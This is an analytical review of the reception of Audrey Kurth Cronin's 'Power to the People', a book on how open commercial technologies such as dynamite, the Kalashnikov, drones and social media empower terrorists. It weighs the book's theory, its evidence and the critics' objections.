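# Reception and criticism of Audrey Kurth Cronin's Power to the People

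## What does Power to the People argue?

*Power to the People: How Open Technological Innovation Is Arming Tomorrow's Terrorists* is a book about the technologies that non-state actors adopt (people and groups acting outside any government, here mainly terrorists and insurgents). Its author, Audrey Kurth Cronin, is an American security scholar who advised Congress on terrorism after the September 11, 2001, attacks and is best known for an earlier book, *How Terrorism Ends* (2009). She wrote *Power to the People* as a professor at American University in Washington. By June 2026 she was directing the Carnegie Mellon Institute for Strategy and Technology, whose year of events Regan (2026) describes in *Critical Crossroads*.

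Oxford University Press dates Cronin's *Power to the People* 2020, but the American hardcover went on sale on November 1, 2019. The paperback (Cronin 2022) followed in January 2022, with a foreword by Lawrence Freedman, a British historian of strategy, and a new epilogue. The publisher's 2020 abstract lists robotics, cyber weapons, 3D printing, autonomous systems and artificial intelligence, and describes their spread to ordinary people as an "exacerbation" of an age-old trend. The paperback description adds synthetic biology to the list and describes the spread as a "continuation" of the trend.

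Cronin explained her starting point in her closing reply to *Roundtable XII-14* (2021), a set of reviews by Deborah Avant, Boyd Brown and Jennifer Spindel, introduced by the historian Randall Law and published by the scholarly network H-Diplo. She wrote that most experts regard terrorists as conservative people who stick to guns and bombs, and she wondered whether that would last. The best data on terrorism begin around 1970, so she and her research assistants spent ten years collecting material that reaches back into the nineteenth century. She concluded that warfare has changed in the most surprising ways when a technical advance coincided with a change in who could use it.

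The book has three parts. The first, on theory, covers how armies and violent groups innovate, and links new weapons to political scientist David Rapoport's "four waves" of modern terrorism (anarchist, anti-colonial, New Left and religious). The second tells the history of dynamite and the Kalashnikov rifle. The third covers the present and three functions that states once kept largely to themselves: mobilizing large numbers of people, projecting force over a distance, and making many systems work together. Its chapters follow roughly that order, from social media through drones and 3D printing to autonomy and AI.

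### Open and closed revolutions

The book's argument rests on a distinction between closed and open technological revolutions. In a closed revolution, according to the definition Brown quotes, "social, political, or economic forces restrict access to emerging technologies". In an open one, the public can buy, use and pass on new technologies, and invent uses for them that their makers did not foresee. The standard example of a closed revolution is nuclear weapons, and that of an open one is dynamite, which Alfred Nobel patented in 1867 for mining and construction.

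Cronin (2020), in *Technology and Strategic Surprise*, an article for the US Army War College's journal, explains how closed and open innovation differ in practice. Closed innovation produces things that are expensive, rare and hard to build. Governments pay for them over decades, guard them with secrecy rules and security clearances, and improve them in small steps, such as a stealthier aircraft or a more accurate missile. Because there are few of these weapons, governments can track who has them. Open innovation is driven by companies looking for customers, and they want their products to be easy to use without understanding how they work.

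Cronin uses "multiuse" instead of "dual use", the standard term for technology with parallel military and civilian applications, because professionals, hobbyists and ordinary consumers are all experimenting with open technologies at once. She also describes these technologies as diffusing, like the telegraph and the automobile, rather than proliferating, like nuclear weapons.

Cronin argues that technological innovation was mostly closed in the twentieth century, at least in military matters, and is mostly open now. She dates the change to 1993, when the US government deliberately began handing maturing information technologies over to commercial development. Her closest precedent is the late nineteenth century, when Nobel, Guglielmo Marconi and the Wright brothers produced high explosives, the radio and the airplane without government programs. She therefore considers the history of dynamite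 a better guide to the digital age than the history of the atomic bomb.

The Kalashnikov, or AK-47, fits this scheme less neatly. It was designed as a military rifle, and the Soviet army adopted it in the late 1940s. Stalin guarded it so closely that, as Brown recounts, Moscow withheld it from the North Korean army it was otherwise helping to arm. That is closed innovation by the book's definition, and both Brown and Stiles (2023), in *SWJ Book Review − Power to the People*, classify it that way. Under Nikita Khrushchev, however, the Soviet Union stopped restricting access and used the rifle to win over allies and as a kind of currency. Factories in China, Egypt, Poland and East Germany were soon making it, Yugoslavia worked out how to copy it, and from there it reached insurgents all over the world.

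Two other contributors to the roundtable, Avant and Law, instead group the AK-47 with dynamite as an open innovation. The two readings are easier to reconcile if one separates a weapon's origin from its later use. The AK-47 was developed in a closed system, but by the time guerrillas were carrying it, it had the qualities that matter to Cronin's theory: it was cheap, plentiful and simple enough to use with almost no training.

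### Lethal empowerment theory

Open access explains why violent groups can get hold of a technology but not which technologies they will want, since terrorists have never found a use for many widely available products. Cronin says her lethal empowerment theory is meant to help anticipate which new technologies are likely to become "popular tools for political violence".

The theory draws on the work of Clayton Christensen, as Avant points out. Christensen, a Harvard business scholar, studied why well-run companies lose to upstarts. He argued that established firms invest in sustaining technologies, which improve existing products for their best customers. A disruptive product looks worse to those customers at first, but it is cheaper, simpler and handier, so it finds buyers whom the big firms had ignored. It then improves until it threatens the original market. Penn State's *Disruptive Innovation*,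 a textbook chapter, notes that many disruptive innovations are not "advanced technologies".

Cronin applies this idea to war, with armies in place of the established firms. The borrowing is plain in the section headings of *Power to the People*. She puts large American military drones, such as the Predator and the Reaper, under "sustaining technologies", calls the Kalashnikov a "humble, yet disruptive innovation", and warns in the conclusion that militaries now face "the Innovator's Dilemma".

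Cronin argues that armies keep improving the expensive systems they already have, while companies sell the public products that do a small part of the same job at a tiny fraction of the price. A small group can benefit from these products without matching the army. Private actors can now do things that once took a trained and well-funded force, she writes, "not at the same level of competency, but good enough to kill". The main gains are in organization and reach rather than firepower. Hammes (2020), in *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones*, quotes her view that such tools empower small groups because they help to mobilize people, extend their reach and give them powers of command and control that they never had.

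The book's conclusion lists the traits of these products, but reviewers report the list differently. The physicist Ruth Howes, in her review for the American Physical Society (APS), reproduces eleven traits and omits price. Hammes lists ten, including "cheap". Matthew Ormsbee, an Air Force captain, gives six in his review for Air University Press. The three versions together contain twelve different traits.

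Two of the twelve traits need explaining. A technology is "part of a cluster" when people can combine it with other new technologies to magnify the effect. It is "symbolically resonant" when it carries a message beyond its tactical value, as the Kalashnikov does on the flags of Mozambique and Hezbollah.

Much of the book's eighth chapter is about small commercial drones, the kind hobbyists use for photography, and they show how the list works. Some details below come from *How Will Violent Extremists Use Technology in the Future?* (Kirschke-Schwartz, 2021), and most of the rest come from Cronin and her reviewers.

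| Trait | The small commercial drone |
|---|---|
| Accessible | Walmart and Target stock them, as Spindel notes. |
| Cheap | Prices for a camera drone started at around $300 in 2021, according to Kirschke-Schwartz. |
| Simple to use | A smartphone can guide one, and the pilot need not know how either device works. |
| Transportable | One person can carry it. |
| Concealable | It looks like any hobbyist's purchase, and a drone over a suburban street is now an ordinary sight. |
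| Effective | In 2017 the Islamic State flew 70 drone missions in 24 hours and almost froze Iraqi military movement, Hammes writes. |
| Multiuse | Civilians use drones for filming, deliveries, weather forecasting and disaster management. |
| Not cutting-edge | It is far less advanced than a military aircraft such as the Reaper. |
| Bought off the shelf | It comes ready to fly, so the buyer has nothing to develop. |
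| Part of a cluster | It works alongside smartphones, 3D printing and online video. |
| Symbolically resonant | Alleged affiliates of the Atomwaffen Division, a neo-Nazi group, have used drones in propaganda films. Spindel asks, though, what becomes of such symbols when the object is everywhere. |
| Given to unexpected uses | The Islamic State first armed commercial drones over Mosul in October 2016, and took much of the world by surprise. |

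Slightly old technology appeals to violent groups because they have no laboratories and little money. They rely on what Stiles calls second- or third-wave technology, which they steal, buy or repurpose. The book's example is September 11, when the hijackers used airliners as missiles. CREST's *Emerging Tech and Terrorism*, from a British center for research on security threats, describes the same pattern of mid-to-late adoption and cites commercial drones, which militants have used to deliver explosives for more than ten years. In Hammes's reading, the practical lesson for security services is to consider how someone might combine existing products in a new way.

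In a passage that Spindel quotes, Cronin attributes most revolutionary changes in warfare to "broader changes in society affecting who used weaponry, where, why, and how". She does not present technology as acting alone, and she warns early in the book that it is not strategy and does not imply any particular strategy.

### The forecasts

The ninth chapter has a section on "The Predictions of Lethal Empowerment Theory", and Cronin restated the main prediction in her 2021 reply. She wrote that terrorists "are likely to expand their repertoire" and gave five examples of technologies they would use more: small drones, robotics, 3D printing, facial recognition and autonomous systems.

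According to Spindel, the book also predicts that non-state actors are unlikely to get or adopt "full" artificial intelligence, but that they will keep using the autonomous and semi-autonomous systems they already use.

The book distinguishes full autonomy from lesser degrees on a spectrum that Stiles summarizes. Automatic systems, at the low end, react to a direct signal from their surroundings and depend on a person to deploy or activate them. Semi-autonomous systems can sense their environment and suggest an action, but a human has to approve it. With supervised autonomy, the machine acts and a human can step in. Fully autonomous systems are at the high end. Stiles equates them with artificial intelligence, and on Cronin's account they did not yet exist.

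Read this way, the forecast is that violent groups may have AI but will mostly lack machines that need no human at all. In her 2020 article, Cronin includes "simple forms of artificial intelligence" among the technologies already open to everyone. She also describes artificial general intelligence (a system that rivals the human mind in all areas) as a possible last stage. By that standard, "full" AI would be a much higher bar than an unsupervised weapon.

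The chapter also describes more specific dangers, including drone swarms, self-driving vehicles used as bombs, and hijacked household devices. According to Hammes, Cronin observes that all the components of small autonomous killer drones were already on sale. The general forecasts, as Cronin and Spindel phrase them, include no dates or quantities, only a direction for five technologies and an upper limit for one.

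### What Cronin recommends

Cronin addresses her advice to democracies, above all the United States. Stiles counts three main proposals. The first is that inventors and companies should know the risks of their products and explain them to the public and policymakers. Because profit drives the spread of these products, Cronin wants to use the profit motive to get companies to do this. Hammes describes this as threatening companies' earnings by holding them accountable for warning people.

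The second is regulation, under the heading "Regulation Is Not Necessarily Strangulation". Cronin is encouraged by Europe, where she says rules on explosives helped reduce dynamite attacks, but she concedes that today's policymakers badly lack technical knowledge. The Gelber Prize shortlisted the book, and its summary, *Power to the People* (2020), describes the aim as curbing the dangers without blocking useful innovation. Judging by its reviews, the book is fairly general about what the rules should contain. Cronin is more specific in her article, where she calls for security standards for internet-connected devices, stronger privacy standards, legal rights over personal data, and measures to prevent the wholesale hacking of databases.

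Part of Cronin's argument concerns companies as much as terrorists. She describes a "new feudalism" in which people buy a phone or a car but the manufacturer still controls the software and keeps collecting data from it. Cars now gather gigabytes of data on their drivers' habits and send it to outside firms, and Brown quotes her warning that many of these firms have "dubious security protections".

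The third proposal is public education in online literacy, to make it harder for hostile groups to influence individual citizens. Cronin thinks a few Scandinavian and Baltic countries close to Russia have done the most to protect their digital infrastructure, and that most others lag well behind. In her 2021 reply, she called for a "middle way" between the repression of authoritarian states and what she saw as American indifference. She wrote the reply six months after the January 6, 2021 attack on the US Capitol, which she regarded as one consequence of the risks described in her book. She expected more such events if the country did not change course.

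## Why did reviewers praise the book's history, and how strong is its evidence?

Reviewers liked the historical half of *Power to the People* best. Brown considered the chapters on dynamite and the Kalashnikov the core of the book. Avant did not accept Cronin's lethal empowerment theory but wrote that she had learned a great deal about both weapons. Ormsbee had many complaints but conceded at the end that there may be no better book on the subject.

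Law's praise carries the most weight here because he is a historian of terrorism. He calls the book the best widely available work on terrorism and technology. He says most earlier scholars studied how new battlefield weapons spread from armies to terrorists, while Cronin studied civilian products and the social changes that came with them. The closest predecessor he names is Ann Larabee's *The Wrong Hands* (2015), a history of popular weapons manuals. Larabee had already explored how dynamite and other technologies favored by terrorists were first meant to benefit humanity and then spread through handbooks, but she was mainly interested in free speech and democracy. Law credits Cronin with working out what the pattern meant for terrorism.

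But only half of the book's history fits Law's description. Dynamite was a civilian product, while the Kalashnikov passed from soldiers down to guerrillas, the route that earlier scholars had emphasized. Cronin adds a close account of the factories, copies and arms deals that moved the rifle along that route.

Law also admired her method, saying he had rarely seen a data-driven work on terrorism make such good use of historical sources. Terrorism studies developed in the 1970s and 1980s to serve governments that wanted answers about current groups, and he complained that too many books in the field open with a quick historical survey full of loose generalizations.

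### Other reviews and the prizes

Hammes, a retired Marine officer with an Oxford doctorate in modern history, called the book "meticulously researched" and recommended it to every national security professional. George Lucas reviewed it for *Science* in November 2019. In a passage that Oxford University Press quotes, he credits Cronin with making a "very focused and compelling case" about cheap, off-the-shelf products rather than blaming new technology in general. In a blog post about that review, *On Deadly Accessible Technology* (2019), Simanaitis quotes Lucas on the paradox of the AK-47, which purists ridiculed as clunky and inaccurate but which was cheap, light, easy to use and very hard to break.

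*Foreign Affairs* put the book on its list of the best of 2019. Its notice, which the publisher quotes without a byline, describes the research as meticulous. Lawrence Freedman wrote the foreword to the paperback, so he is better seen as a sponsor of the book than as an outside judge. The same goes for the former officials who supplied jacket quotations, among them H.R. McMaster, a former US national security adviser. The academic journal *Terrorism and Political Violence* ran a two-page review by Lonardo (2021), and Akhli (2021) reviewed the book for the journal of Indonesia Defense University.

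The book also won the 2019/2020 Neave Book Prize, which rewards the most significant, original, relevant and "practically valuable" contribution to the understanding of terrorism. Professional Security, a British trade publication, quotes Ed Butler of Pool Re, an insurance body that supports the prize. Butler welcomed the book because people who manage the risk of terrorism need to know how terrorists use new technology. The Lionel Gelber Prize, a Canadian award for books on world affairs, suggested in its shortlist summary that the book's greatest virtue might be its "calm voice". Howes, by contrast, wrote that she would have liked to dismiss the book as one more alarmist tirade against technology, but found the volume of data in its notes and appendices hard to discount.

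These reviewers judged the book's usefulness and tone as much as its scholarship. Their praise is good evidence that the book impressed people who work on security, but much weaker evidence that its statistics are reliable.

### The databases

Cronin built two databases for the book, one on innovation in political violence generally and one on innovation by terrorists. According to Stiles, she compiled them with graduate assistants from George Mason University and American University. The field already shared a large database, the University of Maryland's Global Terrorism Database, but it starts in 1970. Law especially praises Cronin for posting her data on her own website and hopes others will do the same, which would help junior scholars in particular. Spindel calls the dataset "invaluable" for future work.

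None of the roundtable's reviewers reports having tried to check the shared data, even though someone had to decide from old reports which explosions were political. Hammes's review puts the number of bombings by anarchists and unionists in the United States at 216 from 1867 to 1934. It also mentions that *The New York Times* was reporting one bombing a month in Chicago alone by 1908. At that rate, Chicago would have matched the national total in 18 years. Either the rate did not last, or many of the Chicago bombers were people outside the count, such as extortionists. A slightly wider or narrower definition of political violence could change the American total a good deal.

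### Dynamite and the explosives factories

The dynamite chapters explain how a construction material became a weapon. Alfred Nobel wanted an explosive that was both safer and stronger than gunpowder or nitroglycerin. Brown recounts that armies had little use for dynamite because they prioritized long-range artillery, and dynamite was too shattering and unstable for that. Terrorists therefore got ahead of soldiers in making small bombs. Nobel tried to control the market through patents and his own plants around the world, but rivals mixed nitroglycerin with other stabilizers and soon produced as many as 125 varieties. Governments hesitated to restrict dynamite, even after a run of accidents and attacks, because railroads and mines depended on it.

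The best-known early success came in 1881, when the Russian revolutionary group Narodnaya Volya killed Tsar Alexander II. Hammes describes a feedback loop that followed, in which spectacular bombings drew people to anarchism, and the new recruits carried out more bombings and improved the technique. Officials were slow to anticipate the bombings because their own experts had not managed to build such small weapons.

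Cronin's main figure is 1,291 reported bombings. Ormsbee adds that the wave reached 52 countries. Hammes writes that the vast majority of the 1,291 took place within 150 miles of a high-explosives factory. Stiles writes that most dynamite attacks in Europe took place within 200 miles of one, which is compatible with Hammes's statement about the bombings as a whole. Stiles takes the pattern as a sign that attackers used dynamite made and sold fairly close by.

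That may well be right, but the distances are too large to prove it. A circle with a radius of 150 miles covers about 71,000 square miles, and one with a radius of 200 miles covers about 126,000, which is more than the area of Italy. A modest number of factories would put most large cities in western Europe inside at least one such circle. The share of attacks near factories should therefore be compared with the share of the population living near them. If nine in ten Europeans lived within 200 miles of a factory, about nine in ten attacks would fall within that distance even if the factories had made no difference.

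Industry could also explain the link between dynamite factories and bombings. Explosives makers sold to mines, quarries and railroads, and had good reason to build near them. Those places also had strikes, dangerous work and angry workers, and Hammes's American total includes bombings by unionists as well as anarchists. An industrial district could therefore have had both a dynamite plant and a bombing campaign without the plant causing the bombings. A better test would follow regions over time to see whether bombings began after a factory opened and stayed rare in equally industrial places without one.

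People and ideas traveled too. Jensen, in *Anarchist Terrorism and Global Diasporas, 1878–1914*, finds that 15 of the 27 perpetrators in his count for 1881 to 1914 had been abroad before their attacks, for between a few months and nine years. The distance to the nearest factory does little to explain a bomber who picked up his politics, and perhaps his skills, in another country. Cronin takes some account of this in her chapter on how dynamite spread, which has sections on anarchist newspapers, "dynamite schools" and pamphlets, the sensational mass-market press and the stoking of discontent.

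Cronin's own chronology also limits how much dynamite can explain. In her reply to the roundtable, she traces "propaganda of the deed", the idea that a violent act spreads a political message better than words do, to the Italian revolutionary Carlo Pisacane in 1857, ten years before Nobel's patent. Revolutionaries had the idea first, and dynamite gave them a cheap, portable way to act on it. The evidence supports this more limited claim quite well, because the bombers plainly relied on a commercial product that armies had passed over and governments were reluctant to control.

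### Rebel victories after 1950

The key figure for the Kalashnikov is how often rebels won. According to figures Brown quotes from the book, rebels defeated state forces 34.9 percent of the time between 1900 and 1949 and 55 percent of the time after 1950. Cronin draws these figures from the Correlates of War Project, a long-running academic catalogue of wars.

Hammes explains how the AK-47 could have contributed to such a change. It gave a small insurgent unit at least equal firepower in a close fight. Insurgents usually chose when and where to start shooting, so equal firepower was enough to give them the advantage.

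Cronin is cautious about the figure. She warns that the Kalashnikov was not the only reason for the trend, but writes that its growing availability "seems to be an important element" that studies of civil war and terrorism commonly overlook.

Even this careful version has a problem with dates, because the Soviet Union at first kept the rifle to itself. Stiles dates its first use in combat to 1953, when Soviet forces suppressed an uprising in Berlin, and Brown writes that it left Soviet hands only during the Hungarian uprising of 1956. Any rebels who won in the early 1950s did so without it, yet their victories count toward the 55 percent. It would be fairer to start the count when the rifle became common among insurgents.

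The trend also began a century before the AK-47 existed. The political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft published the same two percentages in 2001, for wars between a much stronger and a much weaker side, and his series goes back to 1800. The weaker side won about 12 percent of such wars in the first half of the nineteenth century and about 20 percent in the second half. The rifle may have contributed to the rise after 1950, which is the steepest in the series, but something else must have started the trend.

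Decolonization may well explain part of the later rise. European empires were breaking up after 1945, and a colonial power could abandon a distant territory without risking its own survival. Outside support also changed, because rebels during the Cold War could often find a major power willing to provide money, training and a safe place to regroup. Khrushchev used Kalashnikovs to win allies, so a group that carried them was also more likely to have a patron. A count of victories cannot separate the effect of the rifles from the effect of that support.

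Stiles lists Afghanistan in the 1980s among the wars in which fighters used the Kalashnikov against the Soviets themselves. But the Afghan fighters also had American Stinger missiles, and Hammes opens his review with a team that shot down three Soviet helicopters with four Stingers in 1986.

### Why dynamite and the Kalashnikov?

Avant wondered why the book covers these two innovations rather than others, such as other small arms. She called this "merely a quibble", but it bears directly on the theory, because two weapons that spread everywhere cannot show, on their own, why most weapons do not.

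Cronin answered that the book does discuss other weapons, including the Colt revolver, the Remington and Winchester rifles, and a range of muskets and light machine guns. It also considers why three other explosives, ballistite, guncotton and gelignite, never caught on as dynamite did. She gave the Kalashnikov two chapters because no other firearm has had a comparable effect on political violence. It is five to ten times as widespread as the next most common family of rifles, the American M-16, and she cites the journalist Larry Kahaner's estimate that Kalashnikovs kill a quarter of a million people a year. She wrote that the book was never meant to be a "randomized examination of all lethal technologies", and that studying other weapons as closely would have revealed little about how violence spreads.

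This defense of her choice of subject is fair, because anyone who wants to know how a weapon becomes widespread has to study one that did, and the AK-47 is the most prominent example among rifles. The death toll supports her argument less than it seems to, because soldiers, police and criminals, as well as insurgents, carry Kalashnikovs.

The last part of her reply is harder to accept. The failures are the best available check on lethal empowerment theory, because a list of traits drawn from two successes will fit those successes. If guncotton was also cheap, portable and easy to get, then those traits cannot explain why dynamite won. According to her citations, she discusses the three failed explosives on two pages, at the end of two full chapters on dynamite. A longer comparison would have tested the theory better than more detail on the successes.

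### The four waves model

Law's one real complaint is about the book's use of David Rapoport's four waves model of terrorism. He says the model barely covers the origins of modern terrorism in the French Revolution, or the surveillance states that governments built in the early nineteenth century against a largely imaginary terrorist threat. It also omits what Law calls the largest terrorist campaign of that century, the violence by the Ku Klux Klan, other white supremacists and government officials in the decades after the American Civil War. He thinks one result is that scholars still treat terrorism as something only non-state groups do.

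The omission affects simple factual claims. Stiles, summarizing the book, calls the 1920 bombing of the Morgan Bank on Wall Street, which killed about 40 people, the deadliest act of terror in the United States before the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995. That ranking is correct only if one excludes massacres such as the one in Colfax, Louisiana, in 1873, when white paramilitaries killed dozens of Black men in a dispute over who had won an election.

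Spindel also objects that the wave model names the ideology of each period but does not explain why that ideology took hold when it did. She supposes that if the Red Brigades, the Italian left-wing group of the 1970s, had had access to Facebook, they would have used it much as the Islamic State later did. If so, the technology explains a movement's reach but not its cause.

In her reply to the three reviews, Cronin does not address Law's point about the waves. She does answer Avant's related charge that the book assumes states are benevolent, by listing episodes of state violence it covers. The list includes the use of a Gatling gun against strikers at the Homestead steelworks in 1892 and the American government's repression of immigrants in the Palmer Raids of 1919, but not the Klan.

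Law thinks the damage is small, because Cronin's framework "doesn't really depend" on the four waves. He is right when it comes to predicting which new tools violent groups are likely to adopt, since the traits of dynamite are the same however one divides up the history. The criticism is a bigger problem for her broader historical account. Her third chapter is called "Dynamite and the Birth of Modern Terrorism", but the Klan began its campaign before dynamite was widely available. It used ordinary guns, rope and fire, often with the help of local officials. If that was the largest terrorist campaign of the century, then large-scale terrorism did not need a new weapon.

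## What did critics object to, and how did Cronin reply?

The Klan's reliance on ordinary guns raises the wider question of how much of the violence in *Power to the People* Cronin attributes to technology. Two reviewers thought she gave too little weight to politics and ideology. Her reviewers did not flatly accuse her of technological determinism, the view that technology drives what happens in a society more than politics or human choice does.

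### Technology and politics

Spindel credits Cronin with avoiding determinism in principle, because the early chapters treat how people use weapons as a choice. But Spindel complains that political and social context "sometimes slips out of focus in later chapters".

Her main example is social media. It gives everyone a global audience but also multiplies the competition for that audience, so she asks why jihadist messages found followers when most people online attract almost none. One of the book's own stories suggests that technology only partly explains this success. An Islamic State recruiter reportedly spent up to seven hours a day on Skype with a young woman called "Alex". Spindel thinks so much effort for a single recruit counts against predictions of a sharp rise in terrorist recruitment.

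Cronin replied that malicious people and authoritarian governments choose which messages to amplify, often to sow chaos rather than because of the content. Her reply accounts for human choice, but it explains only who spreads a message. She left to future research the question of why some listeners are ready to kill for it.

Stiles wanted more on the ideologies of each era, beyond the anarchism in the dynamite chapters. His review appeared in January 2023, too late for Cronin to address in her 2021 reply, but the book shows that her emphasis on technology was deliberate. She writes that most terrorism scholars focus on the "software" of ideology, strategy and leadership, and "very little on the hardware". Correcting that imbalance is reasonable, but it means a reader can learn in detail how Kalashnikovs reached a guerrilla army without learning why anyone joined it.

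Cronin's other writing shows that she knows how much people matter, which counts against reading her as a determinist. In her War College article, Cronin recounts that Germany entered the Second World War with the most advanced technology but used radar badly, partly because air force officers resisted it. Britain had poorer equipment but built it into every part of its air defense. American submarine commanders had trained in peacetime to stay hidden and find targets by sonar, yet sonar directed only 31 of their 4,873 known attacks during the war. In 1942, the navy replaced 30 percent of these commanders with more aggressive officers.

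Her language about terrorism is less careful. The same article says that dynamite "set off the first global wave of modern terrorism". In *Terrorist Innovation in the Digital Age*, a post for a Norwegian defense research institute, Cronin calls technologies like dynamite "responsible for the birth of modern terrorism in Europe". The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* makes the more modest claim that modern terrorism arose "partly" from dynamite and from new means of communication such as the telegraph and the steam-powered press.

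A technology can change who is able to commit violence without making anyone want to. If dynamite itself had caused the bombings, they should have continued for as long as it was cheap and easy to buy. According to Hammes, bombings in the United States continued until the country dealt with the social grievances behind them, and dynamite was still on sale when they stopped. This evidence fits the claim that dynamite enabled the violence much better than the claim that it caused it, and lethal empowerment theory depends only on the first claim. In the Norwegian post, Cronin stresses that open technologies widen the range of people who are able to fight.

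Spindel also thought the focus on jihadism sometimes distracted from broader lessons about how groups win supporters. Cronin accepted that criticism, explaining that she wrote during the war in Syria and that, until 2019, the Islamic State was the most innovative terrorist group in its use of social media and armed quadcopters. She added that the book is organized by technology rather than ideology, and that it does cover white supremacist attacks and the right-wing and libertarian networks that share files for 3D-printed guns.

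The concession may matter more than either of them suggests. Brown, summarizing the book, says the Islamic State recruited more than 40,000 people through social media. It also governed cities and ran workshops, so its success with drones is good evidence of what a large armed organization can do, but much weaker evidence about the individuals and small groups at the center of Cronin's theory.

### The comparison with dynamite

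Ormsbee objected that dynamite and the AK-47, the subjects of the historical chapters, are "inherently lethal inventions", and that it is "a significant leap" to conclude from them that people should be wary of 3D printing, social media and civilian drones. Dynamite was meant to blast through mountains and the rifle to kill, and he found it impossible to believe that their inventors could not have foreseen violence. He also argued that every new means of communication before social media, including the letter, the telegram and the telephone, carried malevolent messages.

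Cronin's 2021 reply dealt only with the three roundtable reviews, so it does not answer Ormsbee. Ormsbee is plainly right about foresight in the case of the rifle, though Mikhail Kalashnikov could not easily have predicted who would end up using it. Howes blurs the same point when she describes both the rifle and dynamite as cheap technologies developed for peaceful purposes, since only dynamite was developed for such purposes.

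The book's best defense on lethality is that its modern chapters are about more than killing power. They also cover mobilization, reach and the coordination of many systems, and a harmless product can supply any of these. Hammes gives an example from Mogadishu in 1993, when Somali clansmen used handheld radios and cell phones to bring out whole neighborhoods against an American raid. The phones helped gather a crowd of fighters faster than the American command expected.

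Drones are also more like dynamite than Ormsbee allows. Hammes writes that between 2015 and 2017, separatists in Ukraine used small drones to drop thermite grenades, which burn at very high temperatures, on four army ammunition depots, destroying hundreds of thousands of tons of ammunition. The drone only had to carry a small grenade because the army had already stored the explosives at the target. The airliners hijacked on September 11 were harmless products in the same sense.

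The objection is stronger against social media, which is closer to the anarchist newspaper than to dynamite, a parallel Ormsbee himself noticed in the book. Your Undivided Attention's *The Dark Side Of Decentralization with Audrey Kurth Cronin* (2022), a podcast episode from the Center for Humane Technology, describes social media as a "decentralized weapon". Its example is a TikTok video from December 2021 that called for school shootings across the United States. The video frightened many students into staying home, but no mass shooting took place that day. Using the word "weapon" for both the video and a bomb obscures the fact that the video could do physical harm only if someone acted on it.

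Spindel also points out that manufacturers can now collect information about who uses their products, which Alfred Nobel did not do with dynamite. This gives governments and companies a new advantage. Drones made by the Chinese company DJI, for example, sent location data back to the company at every launch, and the US military stopped using them in 2017 for that reason. Spindel suggests that terrorists may now have to worry about where a product was made. Ormsbee adds that software companies can repair a flaw or ban a user after the sale. The dynamite analogy therefore helps explain how a product spreads, but it is much less useful for judging how much control the maker keeps.

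### Can terrorists carry out these attacks?

Howes wrote in an American Physical Society newsletter in October 2020 that Cronin offers democracies several ways to defend themselves against attacks with new technologies, but does not make "a strong case" that terrorists can carry out such attacks. Cronin does not appear to have replied.

The book's evidence is uneven on this point. The Islamic State's armed drones had killed people, but other examples are demonstrations by people who meant no harm. University of Virginia students printed a drone in about thirty hours for less than $2,500 and steered it with an Android phone, and in 2015 two security specialists remotely disabled the accelerator of a consenting journalist's car. Brown's review mentions Rezwan Ferdaus, a Massachusetts man who planned in 2011 to attack the Pentagon with a remote-controlled plane. Cronin accepted this as a reminder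 that such ideas were not new. But Ferdaus got his explosives from undercover FBI agents, so the case is stronger evidence of his intent than of his ability.

Akhli raised a harder problem for the theory, since the Indonesian case suggests that militants don't adopt a weapon just because it is cheap and easy to get. Indonesian militants had taken up crowdfunding and online radicalization, but they had not attacked with drones, which anyone in the country could buy. He saw no significant change in their methods since the Bali bombings two decades earlier.

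Many researchers would not find this surprising. In 2014 the terrorism scholar Bruce Hoffman argued in *Low-Tech Terrorism* that guns and bombs remained a greater danger than weapons of mass destruction. Basit (2025), writing about militancy in Pakistan, says terrorist groups rarely create new kinds of weapons because they have limited resources and dislike risk. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, guns and several types of bombs accounted for over 80 percent of terrorist attacks in the last decade. CSIS says this is because a new kind of bomb that fails to explode wastes time and money and embarrasses the group, while an ordinary shooting already produces fear and publicity.

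Cronin concedes in the Norwegian post that there is "some truth" in this view, because most attacks still rely on familiar tools. But she replies that data going back only to 1970 can mislead, because states then still kept the most important new technologies to themselves. Terrorists with few technologies to choose from would look conservative even if they were willing to experiment. She found much more experimentation in her nineteenth-century material.

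This is a good reason to collect older data, but the recent record is still relevant. Cronin dates the current open period to 1993, so attacks in the last decade should already show its effects. She says open innovation is changing terrorists' choices "gradually" but gives no timetable, so it is hard to know how much their continued conservatism would count against her argument.

The 80 percent figure can also stay the same while people greatly change how they deliver bombs. The two innovations that Cronin studied, dynamite and the Kalashnikov, are a bomb and a gun. Someone who sorts attacks by type of weapon will probably count a grenade dropped from a drone as an explosive, just like one thrown by hand.

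More recent research suggests that adoption is less a fixed habit than a decision that varies from group to group. The Council of Europe (2025), in its *Report on the emerging patterns of misuse of technology by terrorist actors*, calls adoption "highly context specific" and attributes it to a group's strategy, structure, resources and relationships, as well as to pressure from security services. Dass (2026), in *Understanding Terrorist Innovation*, likewise explains the adoption of drones by factors inside a group and enablers outside it. On this view, Cronin's list of traits can identify the products worth watching, but judging whether a particular group will use them requires knowledge of that group. Broekaert and Clarke consider the debate over the causes of terrorist innovation unsettled, and they use her theory in a similarly limited way, to explain technology choices in specific plots.

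Some terrorist groups do adopt technology early. CREST cites the American white supremacist Louis Beam, whose followers were using computers in 1984, when fewer than 10 percent of Americans owned one. It warns that assuming all terrorists are late adopters creates a dangerous blind spot. *Virtual Plotters. Drones. Weaponized AI?* finds that violent groups' first attempts with a consumer technology tend to fail, but that its sellers keep improving it afterward. Early failure is therefore poor evidence of whether a group will eventually succeed.

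Howes also asked for something Cronin has reasons not to publish. Her rules for discussing dangerous technology, listed on the podcast's page, include sticking to methods people have already tried, leaving out tactical details that are not widely known, and never inflating the threat. Under these rules, she cannot prove that an untried attack would work. But she could still estimate how often attempts fail or say which steps an amateur would probably fail at, which would have met much of Howes's objection.

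### States, companies and regulation

Avant objected mainly to the book's view of government, which she thought set order against anarchy and assumed that state power usually manages violence well. In her view, this led Cronin to ignore states' harmful uses of technology. She mentioned American drone killings, which many observers consider contrary to international humanitarian law, and leaders who spread falsehoods on social media, even in democracies. She also cited Cambridge Analytica, the political consulting firm, as a case of new psychological tactics undermining elections rather than helping terrorists.

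Cronin replied that her question was how non-state actors innovate differently from states, and that assessing state action was not the book's main purpose. She pointed to the book's criticism of China, its references on the ethical and legal problems of armed drones, and its accounts of state brutality, including the Soviet destruction of the Russian anarchists in the 1920s. She denied treating states as the only actors that govern technology.

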